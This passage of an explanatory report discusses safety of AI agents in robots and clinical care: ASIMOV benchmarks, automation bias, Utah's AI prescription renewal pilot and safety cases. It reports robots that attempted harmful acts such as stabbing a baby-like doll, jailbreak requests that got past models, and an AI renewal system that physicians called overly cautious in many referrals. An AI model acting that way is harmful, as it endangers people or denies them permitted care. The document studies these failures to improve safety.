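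The laboratory tested these constitutions in 2025 on its first ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of safety questions for robots. The best generated constitution had an alignment rate of 84.3%, higher than with human-written constitutions or with none. At that rate, a robot would still make many wrong judgements, which is a concern if it might handle knives.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced a second version, ASIMOV-2.0. It has three parts:

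- **Injuries:** 319 written scenes based on reports from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury and how severe it would be, and judge whether a proposed action would help.
- **Videos:** 287 generated clips, some of which lead to an accident. The model has to find the last moment when a robot could have prevented it.
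- **Constraints:** 164 images, each with a limit on what the robot can do, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model has to point to objects that the robot can handle safely.

The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in the written scenes 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging the effect of an action, where the top score was 74%. In the constraint test, models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had particular trouble with the limits of the robot's gripper.

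Jindal and colleagues reduced these errors by training a robotics model on just 200 more examples, which taught it to list every object in the image and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. The trained model broke fewer constraints than any of the major models. Its reasoning was also half as long, which is encouraging because a robot has little time to reason.

Newer models have improved on several of these abilities. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe tool calls and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Google DeepMind followed in November with Gemini Robotics 2.5 and ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of requests that disguise dangerous tasks.

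Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of these requests, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which draws on a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%. Both show a large improvement, but an attacker needs only one request to succeed, and these rates mean that about 8 to 18 of the 1,500 requests in the set got past the newer model.

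### Recognising danger and preventing harm

A model may recognise a danger and still act unsafely, so a high score for recognising danger does not show that it will act safely. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of research on robots that use such models, describes tests in which many agents perceived a hazard but did not plan safely. In another set of tests, the most cautious of eight agents rejected only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks. Those results predate the improvements of 2026.

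Refusing dangerous requests also doesn't prevent accidents during harmless ones. For example, a robot asked to bring tea may walk into a child on the way. To prevent that, it has to detect the child and stop in time.

Timing is still difficult for these models. In ASIMOV-2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the last moment to intervene, to within half a second, in only 56% of the videos. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports an average error of 0.96 seconds in a different test, where the model finds key moments in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee. At 1 m/s, a robot that reacts 0.96 seconds late travels almost another metre, which is more than its stopping distance in the basic case.

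Larger models tend to judge better, but they are slower. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News, so its commands arrive with a delay. Google DeepMind also has a model that runs on the robot itself, which avoids the network delay. However, Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models generally had lower safety scores.

Hansen and Xu report that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when someone is near and lets it resume once the area is clear. Gemini Robotics 2.5 adds a method that checks the robot's reasoning while the robot acts. Infobae reports that safe completion of tasks rose by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. It gives no starting rates, so the 43% rise could be from 20% to about 29% or from 60% to about 86%.

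Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, warns that its feature for stopping near people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It recommends several layers of protection because no single layer is perfect. The robots that sorted parts in Mercedes-Benz factories in 2026 succeeded 96% of the time, which is promising for that task, but an emergency stop that failed 4% of the time would be unacceptable.

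A separate brake with its own distance sensor can stop a robot more dependably, but it cannot detect what the robot is doing. In Robocurve's research, one robot was told to stab "the object that is not the bread", when the only other object was a doll that looked like a baby. Robots also tried to put a can of flammable material on a hotplate. A robot can do either of these things without breaking any speed limit, and a distance sensor that stops it near people may not react to a can. Preventing such harm requires a model that recognises the danger, or a rule about knives and hotplates written beforehand.

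## Safety when the agent advises and a person decides

A brake that stops a robot near people works even if nobody is paying attention. An agent that only gives advice is commonly thought not to need such a safeguard, because the person who makes the final decision, such as a doctor or an engineer, can reject a bad recommendation.

But the person can prevent harm only if they notice that something is wrong and have the time and authority to act. Researchers have measured how often people manage this, with mixed results.

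### From the agent to the patient

Harm can get past a doctor in at least four ways. The examples here are invented:

| What happens | Example | What might prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor accepts wrong advice | The agent calculates a cisplatin dose from an old body weight, and the doctor signs the order | A nurse who weighs the patient that day |
| The doctor ignores right advice | The agent warns against gentamicin with cisplatin, but the doctor has closed ten pointless warnings that morning and closes this one too | Fewer pointless warnings |
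| Nobody raises the hazard | Neither the agent nor the doctor knows that the man with the bad knee takes warfarin | Asking him what he takes |
| The doctor makes a safe plan unsafe | The doctor moves the fluids to the afternoon but leaves the cisplatin at noon | Checking the plan again after the change, as OaSiS did |

The patient can add another hazard. A man who leaves with a prescription for ibuprofen gel may also buy ibuprofen tablets at a supermarket, and neither the agent nor the doctor will find out.

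Lichtner, Franklin and colleagues (2020), in *Electronic ordering and the management of treatment interdependencies*, studied a children's cancer unit in Australia after it began ordering chemotherapy through a computer system. They collected 827 incident reports from the first 18 months and interviewed 19 staff. The system prevented some errors and contributed to others. It calculated doses, and when a doctor delayed one drug, it delayed the linked drugs by the same amount. But in one incident, a prescription had the wrong date and nobody had ticked the box marking the patient as ready. Treatment started late, which pushed monitoring outside normal hours and increased the risk.

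Nurses in this unit checked every dose that doctors ordered against the treatment protocol. They kept doing so after the computer system arrived, even though its templates were supposed to make orders match the protocol. One doctor described nurses pointing out that a drug was out of sequence, or that an order gave 110% or 150% of a dose when the protocol required 120%.

The same doctor described treating a child whose test results fell short of the protocol's threshold, because the disease was so dangerous. A program that blocked every departure from the protocol would have prevented this, even though the doctor may well have been right. The unit's safeguard was that the doctor had to explain the decision to the nurses and other doctors before anyone could act on it.

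A person who makes the final decision can also add errors. Suppose an agent gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 cases. The doctor corrects 20 of these, which leaves 30 errors. But the doctor also rejects 4% of the 950 correct recommendations and does something worse, which adds 38. The total is 68 errors, compared with 50 if the doctor had always followed the advice. If the same doctor would have made 100 errors without advice, the agent still helps. But the doctor's review makes patients safer only if it removes more errors than it adds, or if the errors it removes are more serious.

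### Why most warnings are false alarms

Suppose doctors place 1,000 orders, 10 of them hazardous, and a checking program correctly classifies 90% of the hazardous orders and 90% of the safe ones. It flags 9 hazardous orders and misses one. It also raises false alarms on 99 of the 990 safe orders. Only 9 of its 108 alarms, about 8%, are real.

Improving the program in different ways has very different effects:

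| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Right on 99% of hazardous orders | 9.9 | 99 | 9% |
| Right on 99% of safe orders | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 100 hazardous orders instead of 10 | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Because nearly all orders are safe, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on how often the program flags safe orders. Using the program where hazards are common, such as on a ward for patients with failing kidneys, also raises that share.

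In the basic case, a perfect doctor would override all 99 false alarms and act on the other 9, for an override rate of 92%. A high override rate therefore does not prove carelessness. To judge the rate, someone has to review the overrides and decide how many were appropriate.

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) covers three years at a large American teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all types of warning, about 60% of overrides were appropriate. For duplicate drugs the share was 98%, so the hospital could have dropped many of those warnings with little risk. When the system suggested a substitute because of a patient's poor kidney function, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate.

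People who see many false alarms tend to stop reading them, a problem called alert fatigue. One remedy is to rank warnings by severity. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues compared a hospital that did this with one that displayed every drug interaction warning in the same way, in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009). The first hospital's system did not let clinicians continue with orders that triggered the most severe warnings, so they accepted 100% of those warnings, compared with 34% at the second hospital. For moderately severe warnings, which clinicians could override at both hospitals, they accepted 29% at the first and 10% at the second.

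Blocking an order is the surest way to get a clinician's attention, but it can delay treatment that a patient needs. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly complete block on ordering warfarin together with a common antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding. Clinicians gave up the order 57.2% of the time with the block and 13.5% without it. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. A block therefore needs a quick way for a doctor to explain why a patient is an exception.

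### When people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In their review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found that wrong advice from a decision support system increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% with right suggestions to 46% with wrong ones.

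Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of this training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The study was small, and a tool that was wrong half the time would soon lose its users' trust in a real clinic. The study is good evidence that trained doctors are susceptible to errors in AI advice, but it doesn't measure how many patients would be harmed.

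A better agent may make this kind of error harder to catch. If an agent is wrong once in 200 recommendations and a doctor reads 20 a day, the doctor will see about one error every ten working days. After a week of good advice, the doctor can reasonably trust the next recommendation, and checking each one thoroughly would use up most of the time the agent saves.

Explanations help people catch some errors. A doctor who reads the arguments in a PROforma system can notice that one of them relies on an old weight, but the arguments won't reveal a fact that nobody entered, such as the warfarin. Another approach is to have the doctor make an independent decision first and then let the agent comment.

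### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool that works in this second way. Penda's first decision support system used decision trees in the electronic record to give reminders for some common conditions. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), such rules worked poorly for the wide variety of cases clinicians saw each day. Penda then tried an early assistant based on a language model. Care improved in some respects, but Penda still needed a way to step in at important moments without causing alert fatigue.

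The result, AI Consult, reads what the clinician enters during a visit and comments on possible errors. It uses a language model from OpenAI, which also worked on the study. The comments appear in three colours:

- Green means that the tool has found no problem.
- Yellow marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red marks a possible danger, and the clinician has to read the comment before continuing.

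The clinician still makes every decision, including after a red warning.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors then rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. At Penda's size, these reductions would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

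Patients in the AI Consult group did not clearly recover better. Afterwards, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool might have little effect on this measure. The doctors who rated the visits had only the written records, and AI Consult comments on gaps in the record, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down rather than what they did.

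How Penda introduced the tool mattered as much as the colours. At first, roughly 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, with little difference between clinicians with the tool and those without it. (For those without it, the tool ran in the background and displayed nothing.) After Penda began to encourage its use, partly through coaching by colleagues, the rate among clinicians with the tool fell to about 20%. This measure depends on the tool's judgement, so a clinician could lower it by following bad advice. The doctors' ratings are better evidence because they did not depend on the tool.

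AI Consult succeeded as decision support, but it worked alongside clinicians who saw the patients in person. Its results would not justify letting it treat patients on its own.

### The flick of a switch

Removing the person from the decision can be technically very easy. Fox and Khan wrote in *From decision support systems to autonomous agents* (2014) that a PROforma system would need little more than a "flick of a switch" to carry out any decision, action or plan in its knowledge base without human supervision.

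Fox and Khan give the example of a decision support system for breast cancer at the Royal Free Hospital in London. The hospital's specialists met to discuss each patient, with the system projected beside the scans at the front of the room. The system recorded the patient's data during the discussion and could help to assess risk, choose tests, recommend treatments and identify patients who were eligible for a clinical trial. The team could open the reasons for each recommendation and challenge or override it. The team had used the system routinely for about four years, and Fox and Khan describe the improvement in how closely it followed guidelines as very promising.

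Fox and Khan expected pressure to let the system make decisions on its own. These meetings take up the time of many highly paid people, so a hospital could save a lot of money if a system made the same decisions safely without them. Fox and Khan also point out that people once thought it outrageous to let a machine land a passenger aircraft, and now take it for granted.

They proposed four principles for agents that act on their own, in addition to the usual ones of medical ethics:

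- **Intelligibility:** people can communicate with the agent naturally.
- **Personalisation:** the agent takes account of their goals and preferences.
- **Justifiability:** it can give reasons for its actions in as much detail as they reasonably want.
- **Controllability:** they can change its assumptions and goals, and it adapts safely.

These are sensible, but they depend on who the user is. At the Royal Free, the users were cancer specialists who could tell a good reason from a bad one. Without the meeting, the main user would be the patient, who usually can't. Developers may also leave the reasons out. Britain's National Health Service had a symptom checker for the public, written in PROforma, that could have displayed its arguments, but its designers chose not to. Fox and Khan could see practical reasons for this, since many people would not want the detail.

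The switch also changes the effect of a gap in the knowledge base. The designers of an advisory system can leave a difficult choice to the doctor, as Sutton and colleagues did with the second drug for high blood pressure. If somebody then turns the same system into an autonomous agent, it has to make that choice even though nobody wrote the arguments for it. People at the meeting also filled other gaps without planning to. A nurse might mention that a patient lives alone and could not get to hospital quickly with a fever, and the team would choose a milder treatment. An autonomous agent would prescribe the stronger one unless its designers had thought to include a question about this.

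### Automatic prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI system that acts instead of advising, on a much narrower task. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using the system there to renew prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

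The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 eligible drugs for long-term conditions such as diabetes, depression and high blood pressure. The list excludes controlled substances, such as addictive painkillers, and the company also left out injections. But the list includes ibuprofen and two drugs that prevent blood clots, apixaban and rivaroxaban, so dangerous combinations are possible.

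Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the steps that replace a doctor's appointment:

1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity, so that nobody can collect extra drugs through several accounts.
2. The patient sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label, and the system matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
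3. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, an American network for prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
4. It asks about the reason for the drug, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, and recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

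A case also goes to a physician if it is too complex, the patient's answers conflict, or the patient may be having a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

Suppose the man with the bad knee asks the system to renew an old prescription for ibuprofen tablets. If he mentions warfarin when the system asks about other medicines, the interaction check should stop the renewal. If he forgets, his safety depends on the records. Surescripts may list the warfarin, but the agreement describes that lookup as a way to find a newer version of the prescription. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the system should need access to a patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare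 AI* later presented the medical board with changes that included stronger requirements for health records.

### How the doctors withdraw

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

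The state later made the first step stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the state's approval before it can move to phase two. This is an improvement, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs averages little more than one per drug.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will review only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires review of every case. If 10 renewals in 1,000 were harmful, a random 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of containing none of them, and a 5% sample about a 60% chance. Reviewing every case afterwards would find more of the mistakes, although some patients would already have taken the drug.

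### What the first months showed

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When they instead asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Of the cases that the system had not approved, physicians agreed with 69% and called the rest overly cautious. For 1,000 requests, these rates would give:

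| System's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that neither physician approved matter most, because without review the system would have sent them to a pharmacy. They may not have been dangerous. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the company had rated its system's disagreements with physicians from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The State of Utah also says that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

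These results are encouraging but should be read with caution. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. They were reviewing recommendations the system had already made, which is when automation bias occurs. A second physician looked only at renewals the first had questioned, so a mistake the first one missed would count as agreement. Physicians also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention warfarin, both the system and the physician could approve the ibuprofen, and the case would raise the agreement rate.

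Nobody had reported a serious safety incident in the first three months. But a physician was approving every prescription, so this is evidence about the system and the physician together. The numbers were also small. If a fault seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing no such harm among 250 patients. An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the state concluded that its safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

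Utah set a stricter standard for a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs, run by the company Legion. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of decisions in the first phase and more than 99% in the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's original agreement lists how often physicians agree as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic's first-review rate of 91% would not meet either of Legion's thresholds, although the two companies' drugs and patients differ.

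In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That was a good answer for phase one, but it will no longer apply once the system sends renewals directly to pharmacies.

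Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one, so its system could legally act but in practice still only advised. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the state had to decide separately whether to continue it. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the programme but dropped two drugs, butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills) and flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them).

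Utah has gone further with another company, Nolla Health, whose system has been able since October 2026 to choose a first treatment for acne from eight creams and gels. Physicians review its prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients and weekly for the next 400, then check at least 10% each month. Creams carry much less risk than heart drugs, so acne is a reasonable place to try a harder task. A newer renewal pilot, from August AI, ranks its roughly 148 drugs by risk and starts with the safer ones, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

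### Which safeguards survive without the person

Some safeguards work at least as well in an autonomous agent as in one that advises a person. A program can check for drug interactions at every renewal, at any hour, and it never skips the question about allergies when the clinic is busy. Limits on which drugs the program may handle and a record of every step can also be used in both kinds of agent.

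Others have to change:

| With a doctor | Without a doctor |
|---|---|
| The agent displays a warning | It must block the action or pass the case to a person |
| The doctor reads the arguments before deciding | Someone may read them later, in a sample |
| The doctor sees that the patient is pale or confused | The agent must ask about it or measure it |
| The doctor knows that a guideline does not suit this patient | The agent must recognise unusual cases and pass them on |
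| The doctor remembers a fact that is missing from the record | The agent needs better records, or must treat the gap as a reason to stop |

The last three are the hardest to replace, because the doctor did them without anyone writing a rule. A developer can find some of them by watching doctors use the advisory version and recording each override, what information the doctor had that the agent lacked, and whether the doctor was right. Each correct override suggests a new question, rule or reason to pass the case to a person.

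Referring cases to physicians involves the same trade-off as issuing warnings. If an agent refers too many, physicians will be overloaded and may start approving them without much thought. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many of its referrals overly cautious. That would save time, but unless the system also gets better at telling which renewals need a physician, approving more of the 87 it referred unnecessarily means also approving some of the 193 it was right to refer.

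Utah does keep a pharmacist in every case as an independent check. A pharmacist who has dispensed the man's warfarin can notice the ibuprofen, whatever the man told the system. But if he collects the two drugs from different pharmacies, this check may fail too. Every renewal also carries a physician's name, though in the later phases that physician may never have reviewed the renewal.

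## Showing that the safety measures are adequate

Before Utah lets Doctronic's system send prescription renewals to pharmacies without a doctor's approval, the company has to show that the system is safe enough. Good results in a trial help, but the worst accidents may be too rare to appear in one. A developer also needs an argument that covers what could go wrong, what would prevent it, and why the prevention should work.

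### Effort in proportion to risk

Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, proposed a procedure for producing this argument, partly for legal reasons. They knew of no court case about harmful advice from a clinical decision support system. After taking legal advice, they concluded that a court would almost certainly find that the supplier owed a duty of care to patients and to clinicians who used the system in good faith. Disclaimers would give little protection. Because nobody can guarantee safety, a supplier should at least be able to prove that it followed good practice throughout.

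Fox and Thomson also thought that demanding the strictest methods for every product would discourage people from making useful ones. They borrowed a principle from the power and aerospace industries, that developers should make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Suppose a check on the age of a patient's recorded weight costs £5,000 to build and would prevent one serious overdose every five years. A developer who left it out could hardly claim to have met the principle. Paying a second oncologist £150,000 a year to prevent one more overdose per century would probably go beyond what the principle requires. Most real choices are less clear, and Fox and Thomson admit that "reasonable" is vague.

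Their procedure starts with a short HAZOP, the search for hazards with guide words. The team uses the results to place the product at one of four levels, which Fox and Thomson offered as a basis for discussion:

| Level | What could happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | Following the advice could cause significant, avoidable harm | The system recommends a drug that is dangerous for this patient |
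| 2 | The advice does no harm, but the system may overlook something that needs treatment | It ignores a separate illness that the patient already had |
| 3 | The system neither creates nor misses a hazard, but may fail to anticipate a problem | It does not tell other staff what has been done |
| 4 | Nobody can identify any effect on illness or death, even from misuse | |

Every product needs ordinary quality measures, such as a quality plan, recorded tests and approval by an independent person. At levels 1 to 3, the developer adds a "safety life cycle", a separate series of tasks that runs alongside the quality work:

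1. The team carries out a full hazard analysis.
2. Each hazard creates an obligation, in this case for the developer, to design the system so that it prevents or manages that hazard.
3. Tests show whether the developer has met every obligation.
4. The system may also monitor hazards while people use it.
5. The developer writes a safety case, a document that records the hazards, the design choices and the reasons for thinking them sufficient. Users can read a summary inside the application and ask for the full version.

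People may still misuse a well-designed system or use it in an unforeseen situation, so Fox and Thomson add protections for everyday operation. A developer can limit access to people who accept certain terms, to professionals whose registration it has checked, or to organisations under contract. Audit records work like an aircraft's black box. One record holds the medical data and decisions, and another holds a timestamped log of the system's internal operations. "Guardian" functions monitor the user's decisions as well as the agent's. They flag unusual events and can intervene when a decision looks inappropriate or nobody has acted on a hazard.

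### A leaflet finder and a chemotherapy adviser

An invented example shows how much the effort can vary. A hospital wants a program that finds leaflets for patients. During the short HAZOP, the guide words "other than" lead somebody to realise that a patient who mistypes a drug's name could get the leaflet for a different drug and follow its dosing instructions. That risk would put even a simple search tool at level 1. The team decides to leave out all medical leaflets and cover only topics such as parking and visiting hours, which brings the product down to level 4.

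The same hospital wants an adviser that recommends chemotherapy drugs and doses. No similar change is possible here, because the dangerous function, recommending drugs and doses, is the purpose of the product.

| Measure | Leaflet finder | Chemotherapy adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | 4 | 1 |
| Quality measures | Recorded tests and independent approval | The same, plus cancer specialists who review the rules |
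| Hazard analysis | The short one is enough | A full analysis of every step |
| Example of an obligation | None | Refuse to calculate a dose from an old weight |
| Access | Anyone | Registered cancer staff at hospitals under contract |
| Audit records | Optional | Every recommendation, its data and the doctor's decision |
| Guardian function | None | Alert the pharmacy if a doctor orders more than the protocol allows |
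| Safety case | None | Required |

The procedure's weak point is the short analysis at the start. If nobody had thought of the mistyped name, the finder would have gone to level 4 with its drug leaflets included, and the procedure would not have required anyone to look again.

### A small safety case and how it fails

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. They point out that a robot in a retirement home may be physically identical to one in a factory but present different hazards. A safety case for the factory robot would therefore not justify using it in the retirement home.

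Here is a small part of a case for the chemotherapy adviser. The claim is that, at one hospital's day clinic, an out-of-date weight will not lead the adviser to recommend too much cisplatin. The argument is that the adviser uses only weights from the day of treatment and calculates the dose correctly from them.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The adviser uses only weights from the same day | It refused to give a dose in all 500 tests with older weights |
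| It calculates the dose correctly | Its dose matched a pharmacist's in all 2,000 test cases |

This argument depends on the date next to a weight being the date somebody weighed the patient. In this clinic's records, it is the date somebody saved the form, and on busy mornings a nurse copies the weight from the last visit into the new form.

One patient is 170 cm tall and has since gone from 80 kg to 62 kg. Doctors often base the dose on body surface area, estimated in square metres as √(height × weight / 3600). At 75 mg per square metre, the right dose is 128 mg, but the adviser uses the old weight and calculates 146 mg, about 14% too much. The claim is therefore false, even though the adviser passed every test and its arithmetic is correct.

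*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls a doubt of this kind a "defeater". It distinguishes what a developer has measured from the useful claim that is supposed to follow. Here, the measurements show that the adviser rejects weights with old dates, but the useful claim is that the weight is current. Developers should write down every defeater, then either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. In this case, they could connect the scales to the records so that the date comes from the weighing itself. A cheaper option is a guardian function that queries any weight identical to the previous one, though it would sometimes query a correct weight.

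McDermid and colleagues recommend analysing errors in a system's picture of the world separately from bad decisions it would make even with a perfect picture. The copied weight is an error in the picture, so reviewing the dosing rules would not reveal it. They also want the safety case to cover what an autonomous system does outside its intended environment, since handing control back to a person may be impractical.

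Evidence can also be weaker than it looks. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking how much evidence adds to confidence in a claim, and whether it would fit the opposite claim almost as well. Suppose a panel of doctors reads the adviser's recommendations and approves them. The chance of approval might be 95% if the adviser is good and still 80% if it is poor, because people tend to accept advice they have just read. Someone who thought both equally likely beforehand should now be only 54% confident that the adviser is good. If the doctors had chosen treatments before seeing the advice, the chance of agreement might still be 95% for a good adviser but only 40% for a poor one, so agreement would raise confidence to 70%.

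### What a program can verify about the rules

Suppose the adviser has three rules about kidney function, measured in millilitres per minute:

- Above 60: give the full dose of cisplatin.
- From 45 to 59: give a reduced dose.
- Below 45: do not give cisplatin.

A checking program can detect that no rule covers a patient at exactly 60. If somebody later adds "give patients over 75 a reduced dose", the program can also detect that the rules now give two different doses for an 80-year-old with healthy kidneys. It needs no medical knowledge for this. Other tools can prove that the adviser never issues a dose without applying the rules.

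None of these tools can determine whether 60 is the right threshold, or detect that the adviser has no rule about hearing damage, which cisplatin can cause. A program can check that a rule base is complete in the sense that it has a rule for every value of the measurements it includes, but not that it includes every measurement that matters.

Fox and Thomson write that nobody can prove, even in principle, that a medical knowledge base is clinically complete or objectively correct, because it can only capture current professional opinion. Research often shows that an accepted treatment was useless or harmful, so a rule can become wrong without anyone changing it. They recommend that experts read the rules and try them on standard cases, that the content be available in readable form, and that users have an easy way to report problems.

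For robots, too, a proof that SMOF's rules are safe depends on the model's assumptions about the brakes and the floor.

### Lessons from aircraft

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The industry verifies this mainly through code reviews, analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. The failures came from faults in the requirements themselves, or in earlier work such as hazard analysis. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high, and the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in that sensor.

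This suggests that the remaining danger in systems such as Soteria and Agent-C lies mostly in wrong or missing formulas. If an agent is built on a neural network, its developers also cannot verify it as engineers verify flight software, because they do not understand in detail how it works.

Bloomfield and Rushby name three ways in which assurance of AI can go wrong:

- **It addresses the wrong risks.** They think that AI safety frameworks concentrate too much on extreme harm from malicious users and neglect ordinary faults. A fault that harms one user in 100,000 sounds minor, but among 50 million users it would harm 500.
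- **Its techniques are too weak.** Developers rely on random tests and on red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby say that these methods give very low confidence.
- **It fails to explain itself.** People who use a system need to know why it is safe and under what conditions. Full safety cases are often too long for this, so they recommend a short summary by the evaluators.

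Testing alone is not enough to show that failures are very rare, because it would take too many cases. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in N cases, a developer needs about 3N independent cases without a failure. A limit of one harmful recommendation in 1,000 therefore requires 3,000 cases, and a limit of one in 100,000 requires 300,000. A clinic with 5,000 cases a year would need 60 years to provide that many. Critical aircraft systems have a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so the same confidence would require about three billion hours of testing without such a failure, which would take more than 340,000 years with one system.

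Developers of critical systems therefore rely on design. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. The fact that the core does not contain enough of the right material is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, a pharmacy machine that cannot put more than 200 mg of cisplatin in a bag prevents a tenfold overdose, whatever the adviser recommends. It would not stop the 146 mg dose, so the clinic needs other protection against doses based on old weights.

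### Why "guardrail" is a misleading word

Developers often call the checks around a language model "guardrails", which can suggest that one check is enough. Roads also have speed limits, gentle bends and warning signs, so most drivers never touch the guardrail. Engineers can see the drop beside a road and test the guardrail by crashing vehicles into it, but a check on an agent covers only the dangers that somebody has described, and an attacker may look for a way around it.

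Safety engineers instead use a hierarchy of controls, which puts the most dependable measures first. For the chemotherapy adviser, it might look like this:

| Control | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
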